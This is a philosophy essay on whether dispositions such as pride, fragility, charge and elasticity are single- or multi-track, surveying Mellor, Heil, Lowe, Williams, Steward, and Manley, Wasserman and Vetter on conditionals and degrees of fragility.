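We can infer from the theory that whether pride is one disposition or many depends on how we assign roles. If we give pride a single role that links offers of help to refusals, slights to brooding, and so on, then it is one disposition. If we instead give each pairing of stimulus and manifestation its own role, then a proud woman has many dispositions, though a single instance of some underlying property may be all of them at once. On this second count, the conjunction theorist is right about her dispositions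 and the unity theorist may be right about what underlies them. Mumford's two clauses do not settle how much one role can include, so they are compatible with either count. Ryder notices a similar choice in physics. We can give a charged particle one disposition to accelerate, by an amount that depends on the charge and distance of another particle, or infinitely many dispositions, one for each combination of charge and distance.

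### Does a shared basis make one disposition?

Someone who accepts Armstrong's or Mumford's theory might count dispositions by their bases, so that two tracks belong to the same disposition if the same basis is responsible for both in a given thing. But this rule sometimes groups tracks that we assign to different dispositions, and sometimes separates tracks that we assign to the same one. Choi also appeals to causal bases in his 2025 reply to Vetter.

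Copper conducts heat, conducts electricity and shines, and its free electrons, which do not belong to any particular atom, are largely responsible for all three. The connection between the two kinds of conduction is even quantitative. The Wiedemann–Franz law, which DoITPoMS, a collection of teaching pages on materials science, explains by the electrons' part in both, is

κ/σ = *LT*,

where κ is thermal conductivity, σ is electrical conductivity, *T* is temperature and *L* is a constant of about 2.45 × 10⁻⁸ WΩK⁻². So if one metal conducts electricity twice as well as another at the same temperature, it should conduct heat about twice as well too. Even so, nobody thinks that conducting heat and shining are two tracks of one disposition.

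A defender of the rule could say that the bases differ after all. A copper block roughened with sandpaper no longer shines but conducts heat as well as before, so the shine depends on the surface as well as on the electrons. However, if we distinguish bases this finely, we will also have to split fragility. Mellor mentions thick glassware that withstands ordinary knocks but cracks when heated. What makes it crack cannot be quite what makes a thin glass break when struck, yet we use one concept of fragility for both. We can apply the rule only after deciding how much of a thing's structure to include in the basis, and we seem to decide that by asking which tracks we already regard as belonging together.

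The rule also separates too much. Elasticity depends on polymer chains in a rubber band and on an atomic lattice in a metal rod, but the rule allows for this by considering one thing at a time. However, Paterson quotes an example from J. L. Mackie in which a single thing has two bases at once. A piece of cloth absorbs water partly because its fibres take it in and partly because the spaces between them hold it. Absorbency here has only one track, soaking up water on getting wet, but it has two bases. If two bases meant two dispositions, we would have to split a single track.

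Some dispositions may have no basis. Electrons seem to have no parts, and physicists describe them by properties such as charge and spin, which are apparently dispositions. Mumford concluded that such dispositions are ungrounded. Neil Williams replied that physicists can study particles only by bombarding them and watching how they react, so we should expect them to describe only dispositions. If Mumford was right, however, no shared basis can explain why an electron that repels other electrons also attracts protons.

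A shared basis is better at explaining why tracks go together than at showing that they belong to a single disposition. Free electrons explain why good conductors of electricity are usually good conductors of heat, even though the two conductivities are different dispositions.

### Mellor: fragility, temperature and mass

Mellor approached the problem through laws of nature instead of bases. He thought Armstrong and his critics were wrong to ask whether a property is dispositional or categorical, because only words are dispositional. "Fragile" is a dispositional word because conditionals tell us when to apply it. The properties themselves "can just be". For Mellor, the important question is whether a word names a real property, one that makes the things that share it resemble each other. He held that the real properties are roughly those that a complete statement of the laws of nature would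 have to mention.

Fragility fails this test, because it does not appear in any law of nature. Different properties make glass and china fragile, and we cannot combine them into the either-or property of having one structure or the other. If "being hot or cold" were a property, hot things and cold things would resemble each other in temperature, and an either-or property of fragile things would have the same problem. So it is true that the glass is fragile and that it breaks because it is fragile, but there is no property of fragility. The property involved in the breaking is whichever structure this glass has. Mellor thought that this also rescued the second-order view of Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, which he had first dismissed as "empty word-play", because saying that the glass has some basis or other states a fact about it without adding a property.

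Temperature also has different bases. In a gas, it depends roughly on the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In radiation, which has no molecules, it depends on the flow of energy. But temperature appears in many laws, such as those that relate the temperature of a gas to its pressure and volume. Mellor imagined a vessel with silvered inner walls that contains both gas and radiation at the same temperature. Warming the walls speeds up the gas molecules, which raises the temperature of the gas. The radiation then warms to the same temperature, and its energy flow increases. To understand what happens, we need temperature as well as the two bases, because temperature is what the gas and the radiation come to share. Mellor therefore counted it as a real property. He also held that the temperature of the gas and the energy of its molecules are both causes of a rise in pressure, because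 a law connects them so that in the gas neither changes without the other.

If he is right, a disposition can be real even if it has various bases, as fragility does, or shows itself in several ways. In Newton's physics, a body of mass *m* accelerates at *f*/*m* under a net force *f*, so a force of 20 newtons accelerates 10 kilograms at 2 metres per second squared. The body also attracts other bodies, with a force that depends on both masses and the distance between them. Each law covers infinitely many conditionals, and Mellor called "has mass *m*" a "multi-conditional" predicate. The later essay *Cognitive Abilities as Macroscopic Dispositional Properties* uses the word "multi-track" for the same example. Mass is still one property, because the same *m* appears in both laws. Once we know how a body responds to a push, we can work out how strongly it will attract another body of known mass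 at a given distance. This gives a unity theorist a reason to group the two tracks that does not depend on finding a further property that underlies mass.

### Traits that cover a mixed bag

People can show courage in war, bankruptcy, blindness, humiliation, exposure to infection and bereavement. Mellor thought that "brave" might still have a single meaning, perhaps that the person willingly does or patiently endures something unpleasant or risky for an end he or she thinks is good. He gave the example of a prefabricated bridge that would break if dropped on the way to the site but not under the vibration of traffic. The bridge is fragile in one way but not in another, and "fragile" means the same in both cases. Similarly, someone can be brave in some ways but not in others without "brave" changing its meaning.

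But a single meaning does not guarantee a single property, as fragility shows. Mellor accepted that mental dispositions are real and thought that laws connect them with brain states. He did not say whether bravery is one of these dispositions. By his standard, it is a real property only if bravery itself appears in a law, and not just the various states that make people act bravely on different occasions.

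This standard is hard to apply to character, where generalisations have many exceptions. If only strict laws count, probably no character trait is a real property. If rough generalisations also count, fragility may be a real property after all, since fragile things generally need careful packing. Mass is a more useful comparison, because we can learn about one of its tracks from the other. We might similarly learn from a soldier's conduct under fire how he would face bankruptcy or blindness, or we might learn almost nothing, and the meaning of "brave" doesn't determine which.

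## Can a single power have several kinds of manifestation? Heil, Lowe and Williams (2003–2018)

Mellor thought a body's mass is one property, even though it governs both how the body responds to a push and how strongly it attracts other bodies. The American philosopher John Heil thought properties in general are like this. In *From an Ontological Point of View* (2003), he held that properties are powers and that a single power can have quite different manifestations, depending on what it interacts with.

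### A round ball and a charged electron

Heil's main example, which Carruth quotes, is the roundness of a ball. Because the ball is round, it rolls, leaves a concave impression when pressed into clay, and reflects light in a definite pattern. Heil also suggested that an electron's charge might dispose it both to repel other electrons and to attract positrons, their positively charged counterparts.

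Heil used the word "partners" for the things a power works with. The ball's hardness and the clay's softness help to produce the hollow, and the ball's roundness accounts for the hollow's shape. A soap bubble is also round, but it leaves no hollow in clay because it is not hard.

Heil's reason for counting one power here, rather than three, seems to be that there is only one property. If roundness is the power to roll, and roundness is also the power to shape hollows, then the power to roll is the power to shape hollows. This argument works only if the property is the power. E. J. Lowe, in *Powers*, points out that Heil sometimes writes of properties that "bestow" powers on their owners, and then explains that he means properties that "amount to" powers. If charge only bestows powers, it might bestow two, one to repel and one to attract. Heil's examples would then show only that one property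 can have many effects, which Lowe need not deny.

### Lowe's challenge

Lowe defended the view that each power has only one fundamental type of manifestation. He asked by what criterion the electron's disposition to repel electrons is the *same* power as its disposition to attract positrons. In 2010 he argued that believers in multi-track powers had given no adequate reason to reject his view. His reply to any example was that if one description covers all the manifestations, the power has a single type of manifestation, and if no such description exists, the example involves several powers, each with its own manifestation.

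Charge fits the first half of this reply well. By Coulomb's law, the force between two charges at rest is

*F* = *k* *q*₁*q*₂/*r*²,

where *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the charges, *r* is the distance between them and *k* is a constant. A positive result means repulsion and a negative one means attraction. Two electrons one nanometre apart repel each other with a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ newtons, and an electron and a positron at the same distance attract each other just as strongly. "Exerts a force in accordance with Coulomb's law" describes both, so charge has one track by Lowe's standard.

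The ball is a harder case, because rolling, leaving a hollow in clay and reflecting light do not look like forms of one activity. We can explain all three by the fact that every point on the ball's surface is equally far from its centre. The centre stays at the same height as the ball turns, which is why it rolls so easily on a level floor. The clay takes on the curve of the surface pressed into it, and light bounces off each point at an angle that depends on which way the surface faces there. But this gives the three manifestations a common explanation, not a common description. Taken strictly, Lowe's reply implies that the ball has several powers, while someone who sides with Heil will think the common explanation matters more.

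In *Ontology of Powers*, Heil answers the demand for a criterion by saying that a property's identity depends on how it would manifest itself with particular kinds of partner. This lets us tell two powers apart once we have a full list of what each would do, but it doesn't help us decide whether "repels electrons" and "attracts positrons" belong on one list or two. Heil could appeal to his view that properties are also qualities, since we can see and measure a ball's roundness without rolling it. That helps with roundness but hardly with charge, which physicists detect only through what charged things do.

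Lowe assumed that we should count two powers unless we have a reason to count one. Meyns (2014), in *The Distinction of Powers*, starts from the opposite principle, that anyone who introduces a distinction must justify it, and argues that sorting powers by type of manifestation does not hold as a universal principle. By that standard, the electron has one power until Lowe shows that it has two. Neither starting point is obviously right, and both still require a criterion for cases where there are reasons on each side.

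### Williams and the rubber band

Neil Williams replied to Lowe in 2011, and began by arguing that Lowe had overlooked the parts of the dispute that observation cannot settle. If a laboratory recorded how far a rubber band stretches under each of a hundred different pulls, the results would be the same whether the band had one power or a hundred. So varied behaviour does not prove that a power is multi-track, and the lack of an experiment revealing a multi-track power is no evidence against one. We have to compare the theories in other ways, for example by how many powers each needs and how well each explains why the band's responses vary as they do.

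Williams then posed a dilemma about how finely Lowe divides manifestations into types. The rubber band can stretch by two, three or five centimetres and return to its original length, though it snaps if pulled too far. Is stretching by two centimetres a different type of manifestation from stretching by three?

If stretching to each length is a different kind of manifestation, the band has a separate power for each length, including infinitely many for the lengths in between. Williams thought it wrong to credit the band with so many powers. Lowe would also have to explain why a harder pull stretches the band further, since having separate powers doesn't ensure this.

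If Lowe instead counts all stretching as one type, the power to stretch leaves open how far the band will extend. Yet a particular pull stretches it by a particular amount. If the power itself determines that amount, so that the band stretches two centimetres under one pull and three under another, then it is one power that responds differently to different stimuli. According to Williams, "that just is what it is to be a multi-track power."

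A defender of Lowe can answer the second half of the dilemma with a formula. Suppose, for simplicity, that the band stretches one centimetre for every two newtons. Pulls of 4, 6 and 10 newtons then stretch it by 2, 3 and 5 centimetres. The formula is a single description that determines how far the band stretches under any pull. This is a good answer, but the power it describes is the one Williams believed in, a single power whose manifestations vary with the stimulus. The two sides now agree about the band, so their remaining disagreement is about what to call its elasticity.

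The formula does not help with every example, because the band's responses vary only in degree. Carruth calls this quantitative multi-tracking and contrasts it with the qualitative kind in Heil's examples, where the manifestations differ in type, as a ball's rolling differs from its denting clay. So Williams's dilemma, like Vetter's argument about brittleness, leaves open whether any power has manifestations as varied as those of roundness.

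Williams later gave a fuller account in a book, which Marmodoro reviews in *The Powers Metaphysic* (2020). Williams held in the book that each power is a set of abilities to bring about different states of affairs in different circumstances, and that a single property does all these things. Marmodoro asks whether the power or the abilities in the set bring about the effects. If the abilities do, Williams has moved close to the conjunction view, with abilities in place of single-track dispositions. Sets also raise a problem about change, because a set with different members is a different set. An old rubber band that can no longer stretch by five centimetres would have lost its elasticity and acquired another power, whereas we would normally say it had become less elastic.

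### One circumstance, two outcomes

In the examples so far, the manifestation differs only when the stimulus or the partner differs. A power that could manifest in two ways in the same circumstances would be harder for Lowe to divide. Tugby (2010) explains why in *Pandispositionalism*. If something would break if struck or heated, it follows that it would break if struck and that it would break if heated, so one disposition can be divided into two. But if something would either break or bend if struck, it does not follow that it would break if struck, nor that it would bend if struck.

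Tugby thinks we can usually avoid positing a power of this sort. If a house withstands a blow one year and collapses under an identical blow the next, it has probably weakened in between, and so has a different power on each occasion. Atomic nuclei are more difficult, because a nucleus may decay when a neutron hits it on one occasion but not on another, without any internal change that explains the difference. For this case, Tugby turns to C. B. Martin's suggestion that the nucleus fluctuates between having one single-track power and having another. This preserves the single-track view, but the fluctuation has no further explanation.

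Human action may provide another example. A woman in an armchair can stand up or stay where she is, and the choice seems to be up to her. Philosophers call a single power to do something or its opposite a two-way power, and the *Introduction* (2026) to a collection of papers on the subject traces the idea back to Plato. Steward's *Agency as a Two-Way Power* (2020) sets out a problem, raised by Kim Frost, that parallels Lowe's reply. If one description covers both exercises of the power, the power is really one-way. For instance, if refraining counts as a kind of acting, the woman simply has the power to act. If no description covers both, she has two one-way powers, one to stand up and one to refrain. Frost also warns against counting trivial differences, since someone who might cry on any day of the week does not have a seven-way power to cry.

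Frost's own solution comes from Aristotle, who observed that fire can only heat, whereas medicine enables a doctor either to heal a patient or to harm one. Aristotle's explanation was that medicine involves an account of health that is also an account of its absence. A doctor who knows which steps lead towards health thereby knows which lead away from it. Frost uses this to reject the assumption that we always exercise a power by doing what it is properly defined as a power to do. We can define medicine as the power to heal and still accept that a doctor who poisons someone skilfully is exercising it. The two exercises are united by the way the power explains them. In a recent paper, Frost argues that Aristotle's account of two-way powers is the only one in Western philosophy that explains both contrary exercises as non-accidental.

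This solution is attractive for the same reason as the geometrical explanation of what a round ball does: it unifies two things that we might never think to describe alike. But Steward doubts that it extends beyond cases like medicine. Medicine has a fairly clear goal, so we can say what its opposite is, whereas it is much less clear what the opposite would be for a knowledge of French or mathematics. Ian Campbell, whose paper the *Introduction* summarises, questions even the medical example. On Campbell's reading of Aristotle, medicine manifests itself when the doctor contemplates health or sickness, and healing and harming are later effects that it produces only together with other powers, such as desire. Someone could similarly object that a hollow in clay is a joint product of several powers rather than a manifestation of the ball's roundness.

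Steward also defends two-way powers, but she takes the two ways to be exercising a power and not exercising it. When conditions are right, water must dissolve copper sulphate, but a woman who is able to sing and has the opportunity may sing or stay silent. On this view, her silence is not a manifestation of her power to sing, so a two-way power has only one kind of manifestation. Even if Steward is right about agency, her account does not support Heil.

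Aristotle distinguished character from skills like medicine. A skill can serve opposite ends, but he held that justice is a stable trait that makes it impossible for a just person to act unjustly. So even if knowledge of health explains why healing and harming belong to one skill, we cannot simply apply that explanation to pride, which does not seem to be a body of knowledge.

### What tests can show about a power

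Carruth separates the question of how many kinds of manifestation a power has from the question of how it produces them. On the stimulus model, the salt's solubility produces the dissolving, and contact with water only triggers it. On the partner model, the salt and the water produce the dissolving together, and neither has priority. On either model, a power could have one kind of manifestation or several, which gives four accounts of powers.

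| | One type of manifestation per power | Several types of manifestation per power |
|---|---|---|
| **A stimulus triggers the power** | A new stimulus or a new manifestation means a new power (Alexander Bird) | One power responds differently to different stimuli (Williams) |
| **The power acts with partners** | Each power works with its own partners towards one manifestation (perhaps Lowe, who distinguished active from passive powers) | One power does different things with different partners (Heil, C. B. Martin) |

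The choice affects what we can learn from experiments. If powers are multi-track, two different powers may share almost all their tracks and differ only under conditions that we rarely or never meet. For example, a lead wire and a copper wire can be cut to have the same electrical resistance at room temperature, where they respond alike to every ordinary voltage. But lead loses all its resistance below about 7 kelvin, and nobody has found a temperature at which copper does. Before physicists had liquid helium, they could have tested such a pair for years without discovering this difference.

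A multi-track theorist can say that the two wires had different powers of conducting all along, although every test gave the same result for both. On this view, no number of matching results proves that two things share a power. A single-track theorist can say that the wires share a power to carry a certain current at a certain voltage and temperature, and that lead has a further power that copper lacks. Shared powers are easier to establish on this view, but only because each power covers so little. Neither theorist could have predicted from tests at room temperature how lead would behave in liquid helium.

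The choice also determines how strongly new behaviour supports positing a new power. Carruth's main concern is whether minds have causal powers that their parts lack. Suppose that matter does something quite new when it forms a living brain. If each power has only one type of manifestation, this is a reason to posit a new power. But if powers are multi-track, the particles may always have had the power to do it and only needed the partners that a brain supplies. Carruth concludes that multi-track views tend to favour people who deny that minds have powers of their own, especially if they can also describe how the particles' powers combine.

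A sceptic can object that this flexibility lets the multi-track theorist add a track whenever a thing does something unexpected, and so never have to admit that a new power was at work. To answer this objection, the theorist has to say in advance which tracks could belong to a given power, which brings back Lowe's demand for a criterion.

### Can "one unifying description" be the test?

Lowe's reply to Heil depends on whether a single description covers all the manifestations, but such descriptions are easy to find. "Rolls, dents clay or reflects light" covers everything in Heil's example. We could rule out descriptions that contain "or", but then someone could coin a single verb for the same list. Words like "interacts" are vaguer still. If any description will do, each thing has just one power, the power to do whatever it does. Lowe wrote of *fundamental* types of manifestation, which presumably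 excludes such descriptions, but then we need to know which types are fundamental before we can apply the test.

Sharing a description does not guarantee sharing a power, either. Steward notes that a doctor and a drug can both cure malaria, the doctor by examining the patient and knowing what to prescribe, and the drug by acting on a parasite. She thinks these are at least as plausibly two powers as two versions of one. Yet she would say that two drugs share the power to cure malaria even if they work in different ways. The word "cure" applies to all three, so she must have some other reason for grouping the drugs together and leaving the doctor out.

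According to a 2015 proposal inspired by Thomas Aquinas, every power needs a unifying description, but the description depends on the sort of power. Different sorts of power produce their manifestations in different ways, so two manifestations may require two powers of one sort but only one of another. Aquinas thought, for example, that sight and hearing are two powers because one takes in colour and the other sound, whereas a single intellect can understand both. The proposal would exclude some arbitrary descriptions, and it suggests why one skill might cover healing and harming although fire cannot both heat and cool. But we have to know what sort of power we are dealing with before we can count powers, and it is hard to say whether pride is more like a sense, a skill or a desire.

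Mellor's example of mass suggests a more useful test, which is whether the description lets us work out one manifestation from another. Charge passes because Coulomb's law lets us calculate an attraction from a repulsion. Roundness also passes, even though the ball's manifestations look very different, because we can work out the shape of the hollow from the curve of the ball. "Interacts" fails because it doesn't let us work out any manifestation from another.

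The Wiedemann–Franz law connects a metal's thermal and electrical conductivities in the same way, yet they are two dispositions. So the test should also require the connection to hold wherever the supposed power occurs, and not just in things that happen to have a certain structure. The Wiedemann–Franz connection holds only for some materials, and not for diamond, which conducts heat very well and electricity very poorly. Coulomb's law, by contrast, connects repulsion and attraction in everything that has a charge.

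We might describe a proud woman as guarding her high opinion of herself. This is more informative than "acting proudly" and makes sense of both her refusals and her brooding, but it does not let us infer one from the other. She might refuse help because accepting it would be humiliating, or accept it graciously as no more than her due. The description fits either response, so we cannot use it to predict her behaviour without knowing much more about her.

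## Why one conditional cannot describe fragility: Manley, Wasserman and Vetter (2007–2013)

Between 2007 and 2013, David Manley, Ryan Wasserman and Barbara Vetter argued that no single conditional can sum up fragility, even when no fink or mask interferes. We might expect fragility to be among the easiest everyday dispositions to sum up this way, because fragile things behave much more uniformly than proud people. A vase shows its fragility by breaking, whether someone drops it, hits it or fills it with boiling water, so by Lowe's standard fragility looks like one power.

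### A matter of degree

A champagne glass is more fragile than a tumbler, and a tumbler is more fragile than a brick. As Friend and Kimpton-Nye explain, Manley and Wasserman argued in 2007 that conditionals cannot express such differences. Both the champagne glass and the tumbler would break if dropped from two metres onto concrete, so this conditional is true of both, and it cannot be truer of the champagne glass. The conditionals that philosophers had refined to deal with finks and masks have the same problem, because each is still either true or false of an object.

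Whether we call something fragile also depends on the context. An aircraft engineer may call a part fragile that would seem very sturdy in a kitchen. This makes sense if fragility comes in degrees and the context determines how much of it is enough, as it does with height and the word "tall". But if fragility corresponds to a single conditional, it has no degrees, so the context can't set a threshold.

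A defender of the single conditional could say that each context selects a different conditional with a very exact stimulus. In one context, "fragile" might mean that the object would break if dropped on Earth from one metre, onto a surface with a hardness of 90A on the Shore scale, through a substance with a density of 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, roughly that of air. Manley and Wasserman attacked this strategy in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008). Vetter's *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* recounts their example of a sturdy concrete block with an Achilles' heel. The block withstands heavy forces, but a chain reaction breaks it if it lands on one particular corner at just the right angle and with just the right force. The exact conditional may describe those very conditions, in which case the block satisfies it without being fragile. Conversely, we would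 still call a crystal glass fragile if it happened to survive the one drop that the conditional describes but broke in all the others.

### Breaking in enough cases

Manley and Wasserman proposed that a fragile object is one of which *enough* exact conditionals are true. Their general formula is:

*x* is disposed to *M* when *C* if and only if, in a suitable proportion of *C*-cases, *x* would *M*.

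A *C*-case is a fully specific way for the stimulus to occur. If the stimulus is being dropped, each case has a definite height, surface, angle of landing, and value for anything else that affects whether the object breaks.

Suppose there are only twelve cases: drops from 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 metres onto carpet, wood and concrete. The champagne glass survives the two lowest drops onto carpet and breaks in the other ten cases. The tumbler breaks in five cases, on concrete from 1 metre upwards and on wood from 1.5 metres upwards. The concrete block breaks only in the one case where it lands on its weak corner. So the champagne glass is more fragile than the tumbler, which is more fragile than the block. In a context where an object must break in at least a third of the cases to count as fragile, the champagne glass and the tumbler are both fragile. If the context raises the threshold to two-thirds,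 only the champagne glass is.

Fragility then has the same structure that knowing French seemed to have, where someone has to manage enough tasks but no particular one. An object that breaks in at least a third of the twelve cases breaks in all four cases of at least one of the 495 possible sets of four. Fragility is therefore not the conjunction of the twelve exact dispositions, since even the champagne glass has only ten of them. A conjunction theorist could still hold that fragility is nothing more than these dispositions, because once we know which of the twelve an object has, we know whether it is fragile. But the theorist would have to say that a fragile object has enough of the dispositions, not that it has all of them.

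Manley and Wasserman deliberately left "suitable proportion" vague. A man may be disposed to become violent in the evening even if he does so on only a third of evenings. Other dispositions, such as loquaciousness, have no particular stimulus, so every situation counts as a case. Vetter objects that this makes the range of suitable proportions too wide. A fragile glass may break in 70 per cent of the cases in which someone drops it, but in less than 1 per cent of all situations, which include those in which it is safe in a cupboard. The suitable proportion can then be nearly anything between "at least one case" and "all cases", and Manley and Wasserman do not explain what it has to be suitable for.

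Vetter also asks how specific the cases must be. Imagine an object that has a 99 per cent chance of breaking in every drop and a 1 per cent chance of surviving. It is surely fragile. But because it might survive any given drop, it is never strictly true that it *would* break, so the proportion of cases in which it would break is zero. Her remedy is to make each case so specific that it includes everything that happens in a possible world, before and after the drop. The object then breaks in about 99 per cent of cases. This works, but the conditionals now add very little. If a case already includes the breaking, "it would break in this case" means only that it does break in it, so we are just working out the share of possible situations in which the object breaks.

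### Comparing infinite sets

A glass can fall from infinitely many heights between half a metre and two metres and land at infinitely many angles, so we cannot work out the proportion of breaking cases by counting. Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, quotes Manley and Wasserman's illustration of the difficulty. On a line that runs from 1 to 100 metres, there are as many points between 1 and 2 metres as between 2 and 100, although there seem to be fewer. The rule *y* = 2 + 98(*x* − 1) pairs each point *x* in the short stretch with exactly one point *y* in the long one and leaves none over. For example, it pairs 1 with 2, 1.5 with 51, and 2 with 100.

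For points on a line, we can use length instead of number. The short stretch is 1 metre out of 99. For drops, the proportion depends on what we measure. Suppose we consider drops of up to 4 metres, and a glass breaks when dropped from 1 metre or higher. Measured by height, it breaks in three-quarters of the range. Measured by landing speed, which is proportional to the square root of the height, it breaks in only half of the range, because a 1-metre drop gives a speed of about 4.4 metres per second and a 4-metre drop about 8.9. If the context requires the glass to break in two-thirds of the range, it is fragile by height but not by speed.

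We can sometimes compare two objects without a measure. The champagne glass breaks in every case in which the tumbler does, and in five others, so it is more fragile however we weigh the cases. We need a measure when neither set of cases includes the other. One dish may withstand knocks but crack in a hot oven, and another may do the reverse. To say which breaks in more cases, we have to decide how to weigh a range of temperatures against a range of blows.

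Manley and Wasserman considered using either objective probabilities or a measure that physicists apply to the possible states of a system, but doubted that either would work. They added that we don't need a single correct measure, since statements about dispositions are somewhat vague. Vetter prefers to replace the infinite set with a finite sample that is as varied as possible. Suppose Ann loses her temper whenever anyone shouts at her, however slightly, and never otherwise. Betty sometimes loses hers when people shout, and sometimes when they stare, politely ask her to wait or fail to bring the dessert she wanted. Even if they get angry about equally often, we would call Betty more irascible because she gets angry in a greater variety of circumstances.

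Using the most varied sample captures something that a simple proportion misses. But to choose that sample, we must already be able to judge how different circumstances are from one another, for example whether a stare differs more from a shout than a loud shout does from a quiet one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related doubt about Manley and Wasserman's account. Even if someone found a standard for comparing infinite sets of cases, ordinary speakers would also have to be able to apply it, since they understand "more fragile".

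Friend and Kimpton-Nye give a different reason for thinking that proportions are the wrong measure. Any pressure on a piece of metal deforms it a little, so every piece deforms whenever something presses on it. Yet gold is more malleable than steel, and one piece of metal can be twice as malleable as another. Malleability depends on how far a piece deforms under a given pressure, which we cannot learn from how often it deforms.

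### Vetter's two conditions

A philosopher who still wants a single conditional could accept everything said about degrees and contexts but deny that an account of fragility has to explain them. In 2013, Vetter therefore relied only on her two tests for an adequate conditional. The conditional must be true of everything that has the disposition, other things being equal (the condition on bearers), and it must cover every occasion on which something manifests the disposition (the condition on manifestations).

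She first tested fragility against different kinds of stimulus. A spoon or a soprano can break a glass, and an old wooden chair can split when someone moves it to a room with a different temperature. "It would break if hit with a hammer" is probably true of all fragile things, so it meets the condition on bearers. But it fails the condition on manifestations, because the chair shows its fragility when it splits without being hit with a hammer.

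We could instead invent a word, "stressed", that applies to anything hit by a spoon, sung at by a soprano, affected by a change of temperature, and so on. "It would break if stressed" then covers both the glass and the chair. But now the condition on bearers fails, because a fragile vase carried into a slightly warmer room is stressed and doesn't break.

Someone may object that this was not the sort of stress we had in mind. Vetter replies using David Lewis's standard theory of conditionals. On this theory, "the vase would break if stressed" is true if the vase breaks in all the situations where it is stressed that otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. Because we know that a blow would break the vase, we take more care not to hit it than not to move it. A situation where someone moves the vase may therefore differ from the actual one no more than a situation where someone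 hits it. The vase survives being moved, so the conditional would then be false.

The conditional "it would break if stressed *enough*" cannot describe the vase's fragility either, because it is also true of a steel bridge. "Enough" here means enough to break the object.

### Ming, Meissen and Amphora

Vetter's main argument is that even a disposition with one kind of stimulus, such as the disposition to break if struck, is not single-track, because blows differ in force. These differences raise the same difficulty for a single conditional as the differences between fragility's many kinds of stimulus, such as a spoon's blow and a soprano's note.

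Suppose that in some context people call a vase fragile if the weakest blow that would break it has a force between 0.1 and 10 newtons. Ming breaks at 5 newtons or more, and Meissen at 1 newton or more. Amphora is slightly sturdier than Ming and breaks at, say, 5.5 newtons or more. All three are fragile in this context. To describe fragility with a single conditional, we have to complete the sentence "It would break if struck with ...".

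| ... a force of | True of every fragile vase? | Covers every manifestation? | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 8.35 newtons | no | no | A vase that needs 9 newtons survives; Ming also breaks at 8 |
| any size | no | yes | Ming survives 2 newtons |
| at least 0.1 newtons | no | yes | Ming survives 2 newtons |
| at least 5 newtons | no | no | Amphora survives 5 newtons; Meissen breaks at 2 |
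| at least 10 newtons | yes | no | Ming breaks at 8 newtons |
| at most 10 newtons | no | no | Ming survives 2 newtons and breaks at 12 |
| between 0.1 and 10 newtons | no | no | Ming survives 2 newtons and breaks at 12 |

A low threshold includes blows that the sturdier vases survive, but raising it to exclude those blows also excludes blows that break the more delicate vases. Any threshold in the middle, such as 5 newtons, fails both conditions, because it is too low for Amphora and too high for Meissen. Vetter rejects the conditionals with an upper limit as false of Ming, and we can add that a blow of 12 newtons surely shows Ming's fragility just as a blow of 8 does.

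We can call two of the vases fragile in one sentence, as in "Ming and Amphora are both fragile", and mean the same by the word for each. This answers the worry that the example mixes contexts, with "fragile" meaning one thing when applied to Meissen and another when applied to Amphora. A referee suggested to Vetter that the threshold might vary between kinds of object, such as vases and chairs. She avoided this question by using only vases.

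The same argument applies to any disposition whose stimulus comes in degrees. Salt can be immersed in more or less water for a longer or shorter time, and an irascible man can be provoked mildly or fiercely. The argument does not apply to a disposition with a completely exact stimulus, such as the disposition to break if struck with exactly 8.35 newtons. Vetter concludes that nearly every disposition we ordinarily talk about has infinitely many tracks.

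### Which tracks would fragility consist of?

A conjunction theorist can welcome much of this. If no single conditional describes the disposition to break if struck, perhaps an infinite collection does, with one exact track for each force. Ming then has a track for every force from 5 newtons up, Meissen from 1 newton up, and Amphora from 5.5 newtons up. But the conjunction theorist has to say which of these tracks make up fragility.

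One answer is that fragility consists of the tracks that all fragile vases share, those for 10 newtons and above. A vase counts as fragile in this context if and only if it has all of these tracks. But if Ming breaks under a blow of 8 newtons, it manifests a track outside this conjunction, so on this view it does not manifest its fragility, even though breaking under weaker blows best shows how delicate a vase is.

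The conjunction theorist could instead include every track that a vase has, so that Ming's breaking at 8 newtons counts and so does Meissen's at 2. But the lists then differ from vase to vase, and no single list is what fragility consists of. The conjunction theorist could say that Ming's fragility is Ming's list and Meissen's fragility is Meissen's. This resembles Mumford's claim that a glass's fragility is the glass's structure and a teacup's fragility is the teacup's, and it invites a similar objection. We wanted to know what Ming and Meissen have in common when we call them both fragile, and the only tracks they share with all other fragile vases are those for 10 newtons and above.

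The conjunction theorist could also combine the two answers. On this view, a vase is fragile because it has the tracks for 10 newtons and above, and it manifests its fragility whenever it manifests any track on its own longer list. This meets both of Vetter's demands, but it means that Ming can manifest its fragility through a track that is not part of what fragility consists in. The theorist then has to explain what connects that track to the others. A reasonable explanation is that Ming's tracks form an unbroken series that runs from 5 newtons upwards and includes the shared ones. But a bare list of tracks does not include this fact about how they are related.

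Once we allow different kinds of stimulus, fragile objects may share hardly any tracks. Mellor's thick glassware withstands ordinary knocks but cracks when heated, while a thin beaker made of heat-resistant glass may survive heating but break when knocked. If we call both fragile, the only tracks they share are for blows and temperatures extreme enough to break sturdy things too, so a conjunction of those tracks would not distinguish fragile objects from sturdy ones.

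Friend and Kimpton-Nye call a disposition conjunctively multi-track if everything that has it must have all its tracks, and disjunctively multi-track if different bearers can have different tracks. A particular electrical conductivity is conjunctive because, by Ohm's law, every piece of metal that has it carries the same current density in any given electric field. Fragility is at least disjunctive, because Ming and Meissen have different tracks. But Ming's exact degree of fragility, a threshold of 5 newtons for blows, is conjunctive, since any other vase with that threshold has the same tracks for breaking when struck. The conjunction view is therefore much more plausible for an exact degree of fragility than for fragility itself.

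### Does one formula restore a single track?

Someone may feel that Vetter has made a simple matter complicated. All the fragile vases in the example satisfy one short formula:

There is a threshold of at most 10 newtons such that the vase would break if struck with any force at or above it.

The threshold is 5 newtons for Ming, 1 for Meissen and 5.5 for Amphora. A sturdy brass vase that needs 200 newtons to break does not satisfy the formula. If we say that a vase manifests its fragility whenever it breaks under a force at or above its own threshold, then Ming manifests its fragility when it breaks at 8 newtons. Williams's rubber band seemed to have one power because a single rule determined how far it would stretch under each pull. The formula appears to provide such a rule for vases.

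We can describe fragility in one sentence by saying that there is a threshold and that the vase would break under any force at or above it. But this sentence covers infinitely many conditionals, one for each such force, and the set can differ from vase to vase because the threshold can. In Vetter's terms, the disposition is still multi-track.

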